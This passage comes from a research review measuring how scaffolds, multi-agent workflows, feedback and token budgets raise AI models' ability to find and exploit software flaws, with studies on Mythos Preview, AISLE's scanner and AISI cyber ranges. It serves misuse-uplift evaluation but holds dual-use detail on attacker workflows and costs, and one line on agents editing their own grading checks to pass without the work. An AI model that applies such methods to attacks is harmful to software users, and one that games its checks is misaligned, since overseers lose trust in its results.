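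A single agent that listed possible flaws and tested them one by one succeeded 50.8% of the time. A second design used a central planner to list flaws, a specialist to test only the planner's first guess and a validator to confirm the result. It succeeded 36.7% of the time. A third design, in which three agents voted on what to test, succeeded 45.8% of the time. The simplest multi-agent design did best. It ran three copies of the single agent separately and kept the strongest result, which raised success to 64.2% at about three times the cost per run. Its gain over the single agent was clearest when the source code was hidden, at 20 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 33).

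The design mattered more than the choice of model in this experiment, since the three models' averages differed by only 4.5 points. But David and Gervais chose models of similar strength, and a much weaker one would have widened that gap. Access to the source code raised success by 34 points, a larger effect than either the design or the choice of model. The programs were only 15 to 44 lines each, so a planner had less to organise than it would on a real network.

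Specialised knowledge and tools can also hinder performance. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 open-source penetration-testing scaffolds with two ordinary coding agents, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, all using the same DeepSeek model under the same conditions. With only simple prompts, Kimi CLI scored 72 and Claude Code scored 69, better than most of the specialised scaffolds.

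Six of the specialised scaffolds could search a database of security knowledge. When the researchers removed it, three of the six improved significantly, including one whose score rose from 42 to 57 and another, LuaN1aoAgent, that rose from 83 to 90. The databases often returned material that didn't match the target, which led the agents to try the wrong kind of attack. They helped reliably only when they contained tested exploit code for the particular flaw. Giving one scaffold a larger set of tools made little difference to its score. Outside security, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) similarly found that three other scaffolds did no better than a minimal one with any of four models.

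### The range of effects

The table gives the change in success when the model stays the same and the scaffold changes from the first one named to the second.

| Study | Change of scaffold | Effect in percentage points | Sample | Budgets and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singer and colleagues | Command line to Incalmo | +85 | 40 networks, five attempts each | Equal time limits; up to $15 an attempt |
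| Shi and colleagues | Terminus 2 to Claude Code | +14 to +32, depending on the model | Up to 60 tasks, one attempt each | Equal time limits; no costs given |
| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | CAI to Codex | +24 | 33 tasks, one attempt each | Equal time limits but a lower spending cap for CAI; $727 and $1,713 in total |
| David and Gervais | One agent to three separate agents | +13 | 120 runs per design | Equal time limits; about 3 and 9 cents a run |
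| Lin and colleagues, CyBench | CyAgent to ARTEMIS | +3 | One attempt per task | No costs given |
| David and Gervais | One agent to a central planner | −14 | 120 runs per design | Equal time limits; about 3 and 4 cents a run |

These effects depend heavily on the starting point. Terminus 2 solved almost nothing with three of the five models, so the large gain from switching to Claude Code partly reflects how badly Terminus 2 suited them. For measuring misuse uplift, the most useful starting point is a scaffold that offenders can already get, such as an ordinary coding agent. Against that baseline, most of the specialised scaffolds that Peng and colleagues tested would leave an attacker worse off, but LuaN1aoAgent would score 11 points higher than Kimi CLI, or 18 points higher with its database removed.

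## Can a good workflow make up for a weaker model?

A good workflow can make up for much of a weaker model's disadvantage in finding software flaws, but it has done much less to help weaker models turn those flaws into working attacks. Most of the evidence comes from a dispute that began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because of its hacking ability. Several security companies replied that cheaper or older models could do much of the same work inside a well-designed system.

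### What Anthropic reported

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported thousands of serious flaws that software makers hadn't known about. Two of them became test cases for others. One, a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, let an outsider take complete control of some servers. The other, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an outsider crash a machine remotely. Anthropic described the FreeBSD flaw as relatively straightforward and the OpenBSD one as quite subtle.

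The scaffold was simple. Anthropic put the target software in an isolated container, started Mythos Preview in Claude Code, and gave it a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model could read the source code, run the program and use debugging tools. To spread out the search, the model rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain a flaw, and separate copies of the model then worked through the files, starting with the most likely. A final copy read each report and judged whether the flaw was real and important. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

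Anthropic also compared how well two models could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, released earlier in the year, had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic attributed the increase to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, because it had not trained the model specifically for this work.

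Anthropic benefits when people believe its model is uniquely capable. It may also have restricted access for other reasons, since The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* cites a Financial Times report that the company was short of computing capacity. But AISI, which has no model to sell, also found an improvement over earlier models in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

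### AISLE's reply

AISLE sells an automated system for finding and fixing software flaws. Its founder, Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, argued that "the moat is the system, not the model", meaning that competitors can replace the model more easily than the system around it. He pointed out that vulnerability research is a series of different tasks. For an attacker, four of them matter most:

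- **Search:** choosing where in a large body of code to look.
- **Detection:** recognising the flaw in that code.
- **Checking:** separating real flaws from false alarms.
- **Exploitation:** turning a real flaw into a working attack.

Fort gave eight smaller models the flawed FreeBSD function (a section of code that does one job) and explained where its data came from. Each model got a single prompt and no tools, and all eight found the flaw. The smallest cost 11 cents per million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

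The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One of the eight models explained it fully and another partly, while a third called the code robust. Fort's prompts also contained hints, such as advice to consider the kind of arithmetic error involved. He acknowledges that a model searching by itself would do no better and might do worse, but argues that a good scaffold would supply a similarly narrow piece of code.

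### Search

Picking out the right function is much of the work. The FreeBSD kernel has about 7.5 million lines of code in 35,000 files, and Fort removed almost all of it before testing the models.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how much this matters. Semgrep gave five models the whole file that contained each flaw and then only the relevant function, with eight attempts each time. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a test that falls between those two. Vidoc gave a model one file in opencode, a free coding agent. The model divided the file into chunks, and a separate agent then examined each chunk and could consult the rest of the code. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 took part in both studies:

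| What the model received | Opus 4.6, FreeBSD flaw | Opus 4.6, OpenBSD flaw | GPT-5.4, FreeBSD flaw | GPT-5.4, OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep: whole file | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Vidoc: file that the model divided up | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Semgrep: relevant function only | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

For Semgrep, the table counts attempts in which the model named the right function as its main finding and explained either part of the FreeBSD flaw or at least two of the three parts of the OpenBSD flaw. No model met Semgrep's own, stricter standard for a full finding on a whole file, and Opus 4.6 met it in only one of its 16 attempts on single functions.

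Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw every time it had to read the whole file at once, and found it every time it divided up the file first. This suggests that a workflow can narrow the search for a model, at least within one file. But the two companies, Semgrep and Vidoc, used different prompts, and Vidoc judged its own results. Both also have a commercial interest. Semgrep sells code-scanning software and concluded that models work better after conventional software has picked out suspicious code, and Vidoc ended its article by recommending its own product.

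Semgrep's experiment also doesn't show how far ahead Mythos Preview was, because Semgrep didn't test it under the same conditions. Mythos Preview could run the software it was studying and had about a thousand attempts to find the OpenBSD flaw.

Vidoc still had to choose the file. It spent up to $30 on each one, so checking the whole FreeBSD kernel this way could cost about $1 million. Running an ordinary coding agent on a whole codebase doesn't work well either. The internet company Cloudflare had early access to Mythos Preview, and its *Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that one agent session might usefully cover 0.1% of a 100,000-line project before its memory fills up. Cloudflare instead ran about fifty agents at a time, each looking for one type of attack in one area of the code.

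AISLE's solution was to have a very cheap model read everything. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a free scanner that sends every file through the same three stages. The model writes a short briefing on the file, looks for flaws, and then reviews each finding several times. It cannot run programs or decide where to look next. The scanner went through the FreeBSD kernel in ten hours using GPT-5.4-nano, then OpenAI's smallest model. AISLE spent less than $100 in total on this scan, a scan of OpenBSD, and all the related tests.

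The scan led AISLE to real bugs that nobody had reported. The maintainer had already confirmed one, and FreeBSD's security team was still assessing another, a 26-year-old memory error. Since nobody knew about these bugs beforehand, AISLE could not have chosen the code or written hints to help the model find them. However, AISLE wrote the scanner's prompts mainly for memory errors, and Fort expects the scanner to miss many of the more complex flaws that the company's commercial system finds. He does not report that it found the OpenBSD flaw.

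### Detection

A workflow can help a model recognise a flaw when it is looking at the right code, but only if the model is good enough to begin with. The workflow that helped Opus 4.6 find the OpenBSD flaw in three out of three attempts never led GPT-5.4 to it. Vidoc also tried both models on flaws in FFmpeg, which processes video, and wolfSSL, which secures internet connections. Neither model fully identified either flaw. The closest result was in wolfSSL, where a model correctly located a missing check but misunderstood why it mattered.

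Niels Provos reached a similar conclusion from a more elaborate workflow, which he described in August 2026 on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry. One agent directs several specialists, who record their work in a shared journal so that each can start with an empty memory and catch up by reading it. The workflow is part of IronCurtain, an open-source project that Provos built and wants others to adopt. He also knew the OpenBSD flaw well, because he had added the code that contained it in 1998.

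Provos pointed an early version of the workflow at the old OpenBSD code, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw without running the code. To show that the flaw could crash a machine, he had to switch to Opus 4.6 and guide it by hand. He then improved the workflow, and it found unreported flaws in four widely used projects. In one of them, GLM 5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, found an 18-year-old flaw. GLM 5.1 needed about 27 million tokens per investigation, compared with about 10 million for the Claude models, but cost roughly as much as Sonnet ($30). Opus cost about $150.

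Provos tried a smaller model, which could not run the workflow at all. He concludes that the model's quality "sets the floor for what orchestration can extract", and that some open-weight models are now above that floor. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) is consistent with this, reporting that better tools and information about the code made weaker models much better at finding flaws but made almost no difference to the strongest models.

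A model's strength also depends on the kind of flaw. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, Mythos found fewer flaws than most competitors in one category of website vulnerability, ranking 15th of 17 set-ups without a custom harness. However, Semgrep used a different method to score Mythos than it used for the others.

In August, the founder of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, said that Mythos and OpenAI's security product could find no more flaws in it. AISLE then reported 29 possible flaws. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that curl's security team accepted six of them within days, all of low severity. Fort presents this as evidence that the system matters more than the model, but AISLE's models may also have contributed. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend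 against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that the company combines proprietary models with open ones that it has trained further on its own security expertise.

### Checking

A model that reports a flaw in every piece of code will catch every real one, so a high detection rate means little without a count of false alarms. After Fort published his first results, a reader, Chase Brower, gave one of the small models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then tested six models on the repaired code, three times each. Of the 18 answers, 12 were wrong, and only one model was right every time.

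Fort replied that these errors are exactly why the surrounding system matters, since something has to filter them out. His scanner provides a partial test of this argument, because three of the same models took part in both experiments:

| Set-up | Found the flaw in the original code | Did not report it in the repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, function only | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Scanner with repeated review, whole file | 6 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

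The scanner raised fewer false alarms but missed the real flaw more often. Some misses probably happened because the models had to read a whole file, and others because the review stages rejected a correct finding. The table counts only reports of this flaw, so it doesn't show how many other false alarms the scanner raised.

An outside test suggests that AISLE's scanner raises many false alarms. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar, a security blogger who teaches a paid course on building such systems, ran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. Only one of the 30 findings from one model, Google's Gemma, was a real defect. Gemma missed the famous flaw in that run, although it found it in all 17 later attempts on the file that contained it. The blogger then added a stage that made the model work out whether an attacker could reach each reported flaw. This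 cut the list from 30 to 5, and in a separate test the new stage kept the famous flaw in all five runs. The blogger still had to check the remaining findings by hand.

AISLE's scan of the full kernel also needed outside help. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review, and AISLE examined the top 30 to 40 with coding assistants. If those assistants ran on much stronger models, a better model did part of the checking on what the cheap model found.

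Conventional software can check some of a model's findings. When a program misuses memory, a standard tool can detect the error as it happens, so confirming the bug doesn't depend on the model's judgment. Carlini and colleagues say that all 112 Firefox bugs they reported with Opus 4.6 were real. Logic errors, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person, are harder to check because the program doesn't crash and appears to work normally.

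Even with Mythos Preview, human review was the bottleneck. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026) reports that by late May the model had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source projects. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and judged 90.8% of those to be real. Anthropic said it sent the most severe findings for human review first, so the rate may differ for the rest.

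False alarms are probably less of a problem for an attacker than for a defender. Volunteers who maintain a project may have to read every report, while an attacker can try each possible flaw on a private copy of the software and stop when one works. But the attacker then needs a working exploit.

### Exploitation

Mythos Preview had its clearest lead in exploitation. Fort asked his smaller models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and they reasoned well about which defences were missing. He then told them the attack code was too large for the space available. None proposed Mythos Preview's solution of delivering the code in several pieces. Some suggested other approaches that Fort considered plausible but did not test. He accepts that this kind of invention may be what sets Mythos Preview apart, although he expects tools would narrow the gap. AISLE says it doesn't claim to match Mythos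 Preview at writing exploits without human help. Vidoc did not attempt exploitation.

Cloudflare gave other leading models the same tools and harness as Mythos Preview. These models found many of the same bugs and sometimes explained them well, but they tended to stop before combining several small flaws into one serious attack, which Mythos Preview could do. Cloudflare gives no numbers, and it sells protection against such attacks. Still, it credits both the model and the harness, so its account is less one-sided than most.

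*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview achieved full control with 21 of the 41 browser-engine flaws in ExploitBench. No other model achieved it with any of the flaws in the same harness. One of them did so with two flaws in a proprietary scaffold, so a better scaffold helped a little but left most of the gap. Cheng's team works for Anthropic, but the benchmark's academic developers verified the results.

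Mythos Preview's lead is much smaller on *ExploitGym* (2026), another benchmark. Each model ran in the coding agent that its developer recommends and had to exploit specific known flaws. Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 120 times, and Opus 4.6 15 times. The totals rise to 226 for Mythos Preview and about 210 for GPT-5.5 if they include break-ins through a flaw other than the intended one. These larger totals are more relevant to misuse because an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked. But GPT-5.5 was also a leading model, so its close result isn't an example of a workflow making up for a weak model.

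Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early in ExploitGym because they decided a flaw could not be exploited. A prompt to keep going, like the one Anthropic tried on ExploitBench, might recover some of those attempts.

O'Connor and Roccia (2026), in *Mythos*, go further and argue that a bit more engineering would close the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Neither had used Mythos Preview, and they don't test the claim. Their strongest example is a mid-tier open-weight model that, inside a specially designed system, found ten unknown flaws in Google's Chrome browser. This is impressive evidence about finding flaws, but not much evidence about exploiting them. The work may also have been expensive. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports that what appears to be the same project used a cluster of 192 graphics processors for a week.

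Noticing a weakness can be harder than exploiting it. *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (2026) tested small open-weight models on machines with known kinds of weakness and found that noticing the weakness was the main obstacle. When the attack method is known, a workflow can also supply it ready-made, as Incalmo did with its library of exploits.

An expert can sometimes make up for a weaker model when exploiting a new flaw. Carlini and colleagues mention that an outside company got Opus 4.6 to exploit the FreeBSD flaw with human guidance, which Mythos Preview didn't need. They also say that Anthropic engineers with no security training got a working exploit from Mythos Preview overnight. An experienced attacker might therefore manage with the older model and a good workflow, but a beginner would gain much more from the newer model.

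## What do feedback and larger compute budgets add?

Feedback and larger budgets can turn many failed attacks into successful ones, but only if there is a reliable way to tell when an attempt has worked. There often is for software attacks, but not for many other harms.

Feedback can work within a run or between runs. Within a run, the model acts, sees the result and tries again until an automatic check confirms success or the budget runs out. Between runs, the model or its operator changes the wrapper by saving notes, writing reusable instructions (often called skills) or searching for a better workflow, and the next run starts from the improved version. If the shopkeeper's agent crashes on the March spreadsheet and rewrites its program, that is feedback within a run. If it also saves a note to check column names first, the note helps with next year's run.

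### Why repeated attempts need a check

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing a task, and each attempt is independent of the others. With *p* as the chance of success in one attempt and *k* as the number of attempts:

**P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. An attacker who can recognise a successful attempt has that 64% chance. If he can't recognise it and can use only one result, he has to pick at random, so his chance stays at 5% however many attempts he makes.

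Most checks fall somewhere in between. A check might pass 90% of successes but also 10% of failures. If 50 of 1,000 attempts succeed, 45 of those successes pass, along with 95 of the 950 failures. Only 45 of the 140 results that pass, or 32%, are real successes. An attacker who makes up to 20 attempts and uses the first result that passes would succeed about 31% of the time. More attempts could not raise that above 32%, so he would gain more by spending his money on a better check.

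Real attempts are also not independent in the way the formula assumes. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran a simple agent 16 times on each of a set of capture-the-flag tasks. Using the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1, the agent solved an average of 14.5% of the tasks per attempt. If every attempt at every task had an independent 14.5% chance of success, 16 attempts would have solved about 92% of the tasks, but the agent solved only 20.3%. Repeating the same approach did not help on most tasks, which the agent failed all 16 times.

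Feedback helps because the model can use it to change its next attempt. *Interaction Scaling* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard programming tasks and compared strategies at equal token budgets. When the model wrote many separate solutions and a perfect checker picked the best, the pass rate stopped rising at 86.7%. When the model saw which test had failed and revised its code, the best version of this feedback loop passed every task in all three repeats. The same tests guided the revisions and determined the score, so some programs might still fail on other inputs. That would matter less to an attacker, who often needs a program to work only once.

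Poor feedback can lower the quality of a model's output. In another of Li and Shi's experiments, a model reviewed slides from screenshots, and its advice made the layouts worse. Feedback from software that measured each element's position on the page led to repairs.

### AISI's cyber ranges

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* provides the clearest evidence on large compute budgets in security. AISI tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two cyber ranges, one involving a 32-step attack on a corporate network and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

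Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and the gains had not levelled off. The operator needed no particular technical skill for this. But each further gain of the same size required roughly ten times as many tokens.

Better models made a larger difference than bigger budgets. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps on the corporate network and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. But that improvement took 18 months of model development, and anyone with the money can raise a budget the same day. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps. On the industrial range, even the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps.

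Those results were soon out of date. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the corporate attack in 3 of 10. No model AISI tested had completed the corporate attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluation that stopped at 10 million would have recorded no completions.

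The ranges were easier than most real targets because nobody was defending them and the model started with access to the network. A defender who noticed the early mistakes could end an attack long before the model had used 100 million tokens.

### What a larger budget costs

Running a model with a large budget costs little by the standards of organised crime. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests in which AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger budgets than usual on their private sets of tasks. With AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget exceeded 10 million tokens. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, which cost under $1 on average for easier tasks and almost $100 for a few of the hardest.

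Irregular recommends measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. If a run costs $10 and succeeds 30% of the time, each success costs about $33. A very small budget makes each success expensive because hardly any runs succeed. Beyond some point, raising the budget also makes each success more expensive, because it mostly prolongs runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake.

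Extra spending may help attackers more than defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested the same models on capture-the-flag tasks and on investigations of past security incidents. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of the attack tasks with a limit of $0.80 per task and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10. On the investigations, doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The researchers think investigators depend more on choosing the right searches. But the two comparisons cover different spending ranges, so the investigations might also have shown a larger gain between $0.80 and $2.10.

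### Why newer models use large budgets better

Until late 2025, larger token budgets often helped little. AISI found that older models lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and planned poorly over long tasks. Newer models are more likely to use the extra tokens productively.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks for AISI. Newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and by solving the same tasks more consistently. They also needed fewer tokens on capture-the-flag tasks, but this improvement was less consistent across the other benchmarks.

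Harder tasks tend to need more tokens, so a low token limit hides the progress that matters most. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the number of tokens needed to solve a task rose roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. An agent needs thousands of tokens for tasks that take a person a minute, and millions for tasks that take an hour. AISI estimated that a leading model could complete cyber tasks of about 2 hours 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend is uneven, however, and newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks.

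AISI could not say precisely how much of this gain came from the model and how much from the scaffold. Newer models gained more than older ones in the same type of scaffold, so the ability to use a large budget depends at least partly on the model. But when the model's memory filled up, the run could continue only because the scaffold replaced the earlier part of the record with a summary. Testing old and new models with and without this feature would show how much of the gain depends on it.

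### Where extra tokens stop helping

McFadyen and colleagues also tested larger budgets than usual on tasks outside security. The gains below are averages across models, and those on the mathematics and expert-question benchmarks varied widely.

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
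| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because their budgets were already generous. HealthBench's usual budget, by contrast, was tiny, but making it hundreds of times larger still made almost no difference. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. A model can't check medical advice this way.

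On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model answer repeatedly raised its score by 25.2 points when it was told whether each answer was correct and by 9.3 points when it was not. Even the 9.3-point gain is a generous estimate, because a question counted as correct if any of the model's answers was right. On HealthBench, models sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one, and a user without the answer key could easily end up using the worse answer.

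In its cyber tests, AISI always gave the models feedback when they succeeded, so the results don't show how well the models would do against a target where success is hard to see.

Even with good feedback, a long run can get stuck. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All of them kept improving, but their gains slowed, and beyond a certain point continuing a run was no better than making fresh attempts. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), a study of agents that train other models, suggests one reason. On harder tasks, the agents spent their extra tokens refining their initial strategy and did not find a better one.

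### An attacker who improves the agent

An attacker can use what he learns from a stuck run to change the agent before the next one. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, a study led from Princeton University, measured how much this could achieve on a small budget. They imagined an attacker with an open-weight model, no outside help and no access to a stronger model. He could improve his agent in five ways:

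- make more attempts at each task
- allow more turns in each attempt
- have the model rewrite its instructions after a failure
- train the model further on its own successful runs
- have the model search for a better workflow

The attacker's budget was eight hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, at a total cost of less than $36. The original agent solved 58% of 36 capture-the-flag tasks in a single attempt. Rewriting the instructions after each failure was the best use of the budget. It raised performance by more than 40% in relative terms, which implies a success rate above 81%, and it beat retrying the same number of times without changes.

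Part of the gain came from retrying, since the researchers compared several attempts with a single-attempt baseline. The tasks were also easy, coming from a competition for high-school students, and the model dates from 2024. The 40% figure is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker could gain today, but the experiment shows that one fixed test can miss improvements that take little compute.

The value of feedback and extra compute depends largely on whether the attacker can start again. He can attack a program on his own computer as often as he likes, starting from the same state each time. If a live login page locks the account after a few failures, he has to improve his agent beforehand on a similar target, by training the model or searching for a better workflow. Wei and colleagues found that these methods needed more compute. Further training changes the model's weights, so any gain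 from it should be attributed to the model rather than the tools around it.

Fan and colleagues extended the idea in 2026 with CyberEvolver, a system in which a model reads the record of a failed attempt, diagnoses what went wrong and edits the scaffold. The model can change the agent's overall strategy, its rules for using the command line, how the scaffold presents results, and a library of reusable skills. The system creates several edited versions at once and continues with the most promising.

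CyberEvolver was tested with four models on three sets of hacking tasks. With at most 16 attempts per target, it solved 13.6 percentage points more of the tasks than the unchanged agent did with 16 attempts, and used 17.5% fewer tokens. The gain ranged from 5 to 39 points depending on the model and the tasks. Increasing the unchanged agent's attempts from 4 to 16 added only 1.4 points.

This is strong evidence that a scaffold can improve without a better model, but each improvement was for one target, and Fan and colleagues did not test whether it helps with others. Someone selling a scaffold would need the improvements to carry over, because customers attack many different targets and most would not want to pay for 16 attempts at each.

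### Do saved lessons carry over?

The evidence that lessons from one target help with others is weaker. Fan and colleagues also tested ACE, a system that collects advice from many tasks in a shared playbook. With four attempts each, the agent with the playbook did worse than the unchanged agent in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and task set. Security targets differ so much that advice from one can be wrong for another.

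*When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 180 runs on 15 capture-the-flag challenges. The model and tools stayed the same, but the written guidance ranged from almost nothing to more than 4,000 lines. Agents succeeded in 77.8% of runs with minimal guidance, 82.2% with lessons from earlier sessions, and 86.7% with all the guidance. The 8.9-point difference between the least and the most guidance could easily be due to chance, as its 95% interval runs from −6.8 to 24.6 points.

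Chacko and colleagues suggest that fast, clear feedback from the tools already gave the agents most of the information in the guidance. This is plausible but unproven. The agents also succeeded so often without guidance that they had little room to improve.

### Scaffolds that rewrite themselves

Another approach is to improve the scaffold's code across many tasks, in the hope that the changes will also work on new ones. The main studies used harmless tasks. In *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent wrote and tested about 60 scaffolds in a typical search, while the model inside them stayed fixed. One of the scaffolds it wrote for mathematics raised the scores of five models not used in the search by an average of 4.7 points.

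The coding agent wrote better scaffolds when it could see why earlier versions had failed. On a text-classification task, the scaffolds had a median accuracy of 34.6% when the agent saw only earlier code and scores, and 50.0% when it could also read full records of the runs. The workflow search in the Princeton study had only scores, which may explain why it was so erratic.

It's hard to say whether gains like these come from the scaffold or from a model. The finished scaffolds are ordinary code, but Lee and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write them, including some for weaker models. An offender could use a strong model once to build a scaffold and then run it with an open-weight model that no company can switch off.

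Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, avoided this problem by having each model rewrite its own scaffold. Each model started with 49 lines of code and revised them five times, after batches of 60 tasks from five benchmarks. On new tasks from those benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 scored about 5 points higher than with the original code. GLM-5.3-Flash, a weaker model, gained less than 2 points, which could be chance, and GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell. A model apparently has to be fairly capable before it can improve its own scaffold.

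The successful models added features that engineers already build into coding agents, such as shortening long outputs, summarising old messages and checking whether a job is finished. Their automatically built scaffolds scored about the same as Codex and Claude Code, so someone who already had one of those products would have gained almost nothing on these tasks.

Improvements can also disappear on unfamiliar work. GPT-5.6 Sol's scaffold scored 12.5 points above the original on five unseen benchmarks, but most of that gain came from one of them. Xu cites several earlier studies in which gains shrank or vanished on new tasks. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, recommend changing one part of a scaffold at a time and keeping a change only if it also works on separate test tasks. They also recommend denying the agent access to the grading software, because an agent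 that can edit its own check may learn to pass it without doing the work.

Shah and Kathrotia describe a useful way to tell whether the scaffold or the model caused a failure. If the model identifies the right solution but a tool rejects its command or the run stops too early, the scaffold needs fixing. If the tools work and the model still gets the problem wrong every time, a better scaffold probably won't help.

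### Harms without a quick signal

These methods suit attacks on software that an offender can copy and test in private. They are harder to use against a live network, because the offender may not know enough about it to build a realistic copy.

In fraud, feedback has to come from real victims, who may take days to reply or never reply, and a clumsy message can lose a victim for good. A gang with thousands of targets can still compare which messages bring in money and improve the next batch, much as exploit-kit sellers improved their products for all their customers at once. This kind of feedback favours gangs that already operate on a large scale.

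Work on biological weapons produces the least useful feedback. An experiment costs money and can take days or weeks. It may endanger the person doing it, and it may fail without showing which step went wrong. A model can criticise a plan immediately, but its criticism does not test whether the plan works, so generating more plans would not help someone who cannot tell which ones are good.

Written expertise may matter more in these cases. Chacko and colleagues cite a benchmark on which prepared guidance raised success by 51.9 points in healthcare but only 4.5 in software engineering. They suspect that guidance is most valuable where the environment gives little feedback. If that also holds for harmful tasks, expert instructions would add more to a biology wrapper than automatic retries would, and someone with the expertise would have to write those instructions.

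## Do wrappers matter less as models improve?

Wrappers now matter less on some familiar tasks, such as fixing software bugs. On harder or newer tasks, however, strong models sometimes gain more from a good scaffold than weaker models do. Evaluators therefore can't assume that the performance gap between a plain scaffold and a good one will close as models improve.

Wrappers may matter less as models improve because developers can see which wrapper features help a model and train the next one to do the same things unprompted. In 2022, for example, researchers found that models solved more maths problems when the prompt contained examples worked out step by step. Developers now train models to reason this way before answering, so such examples help much less. Developers could likewise train models to plan long jobs, notice errors and check whether the work is finished without a wrapper.

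Training can replace only the parts of a wrapper that make up for the model's weaknesses; it can't replace the software that runs the model's commands, a copy of the target to practise on, or a seller who answers customers' questions.

### An estimate from 2023

A widely repeated estimate of what these additions are worth comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed techniques for improving a model after its main training, including better prompts, tools and agent scaffolds. To compare gains on different tests, they calculated the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would have produced the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

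1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of compute *C*, without the technique.
2. Measure its score with the technique.
3. Estimate *C′*, the training compute a model would need to reach the higher score without the technique.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

For example, on two sets of maths problems, step-by-step prompting improved a Google model with 62 billion parameters more than enlarging it to 540 billion did. Google trained both sizes on the same amount of text, so training compute rose in proportion to size, and the gain from prompting was equivalent to using about 9 times as much training compute (540 / 62).

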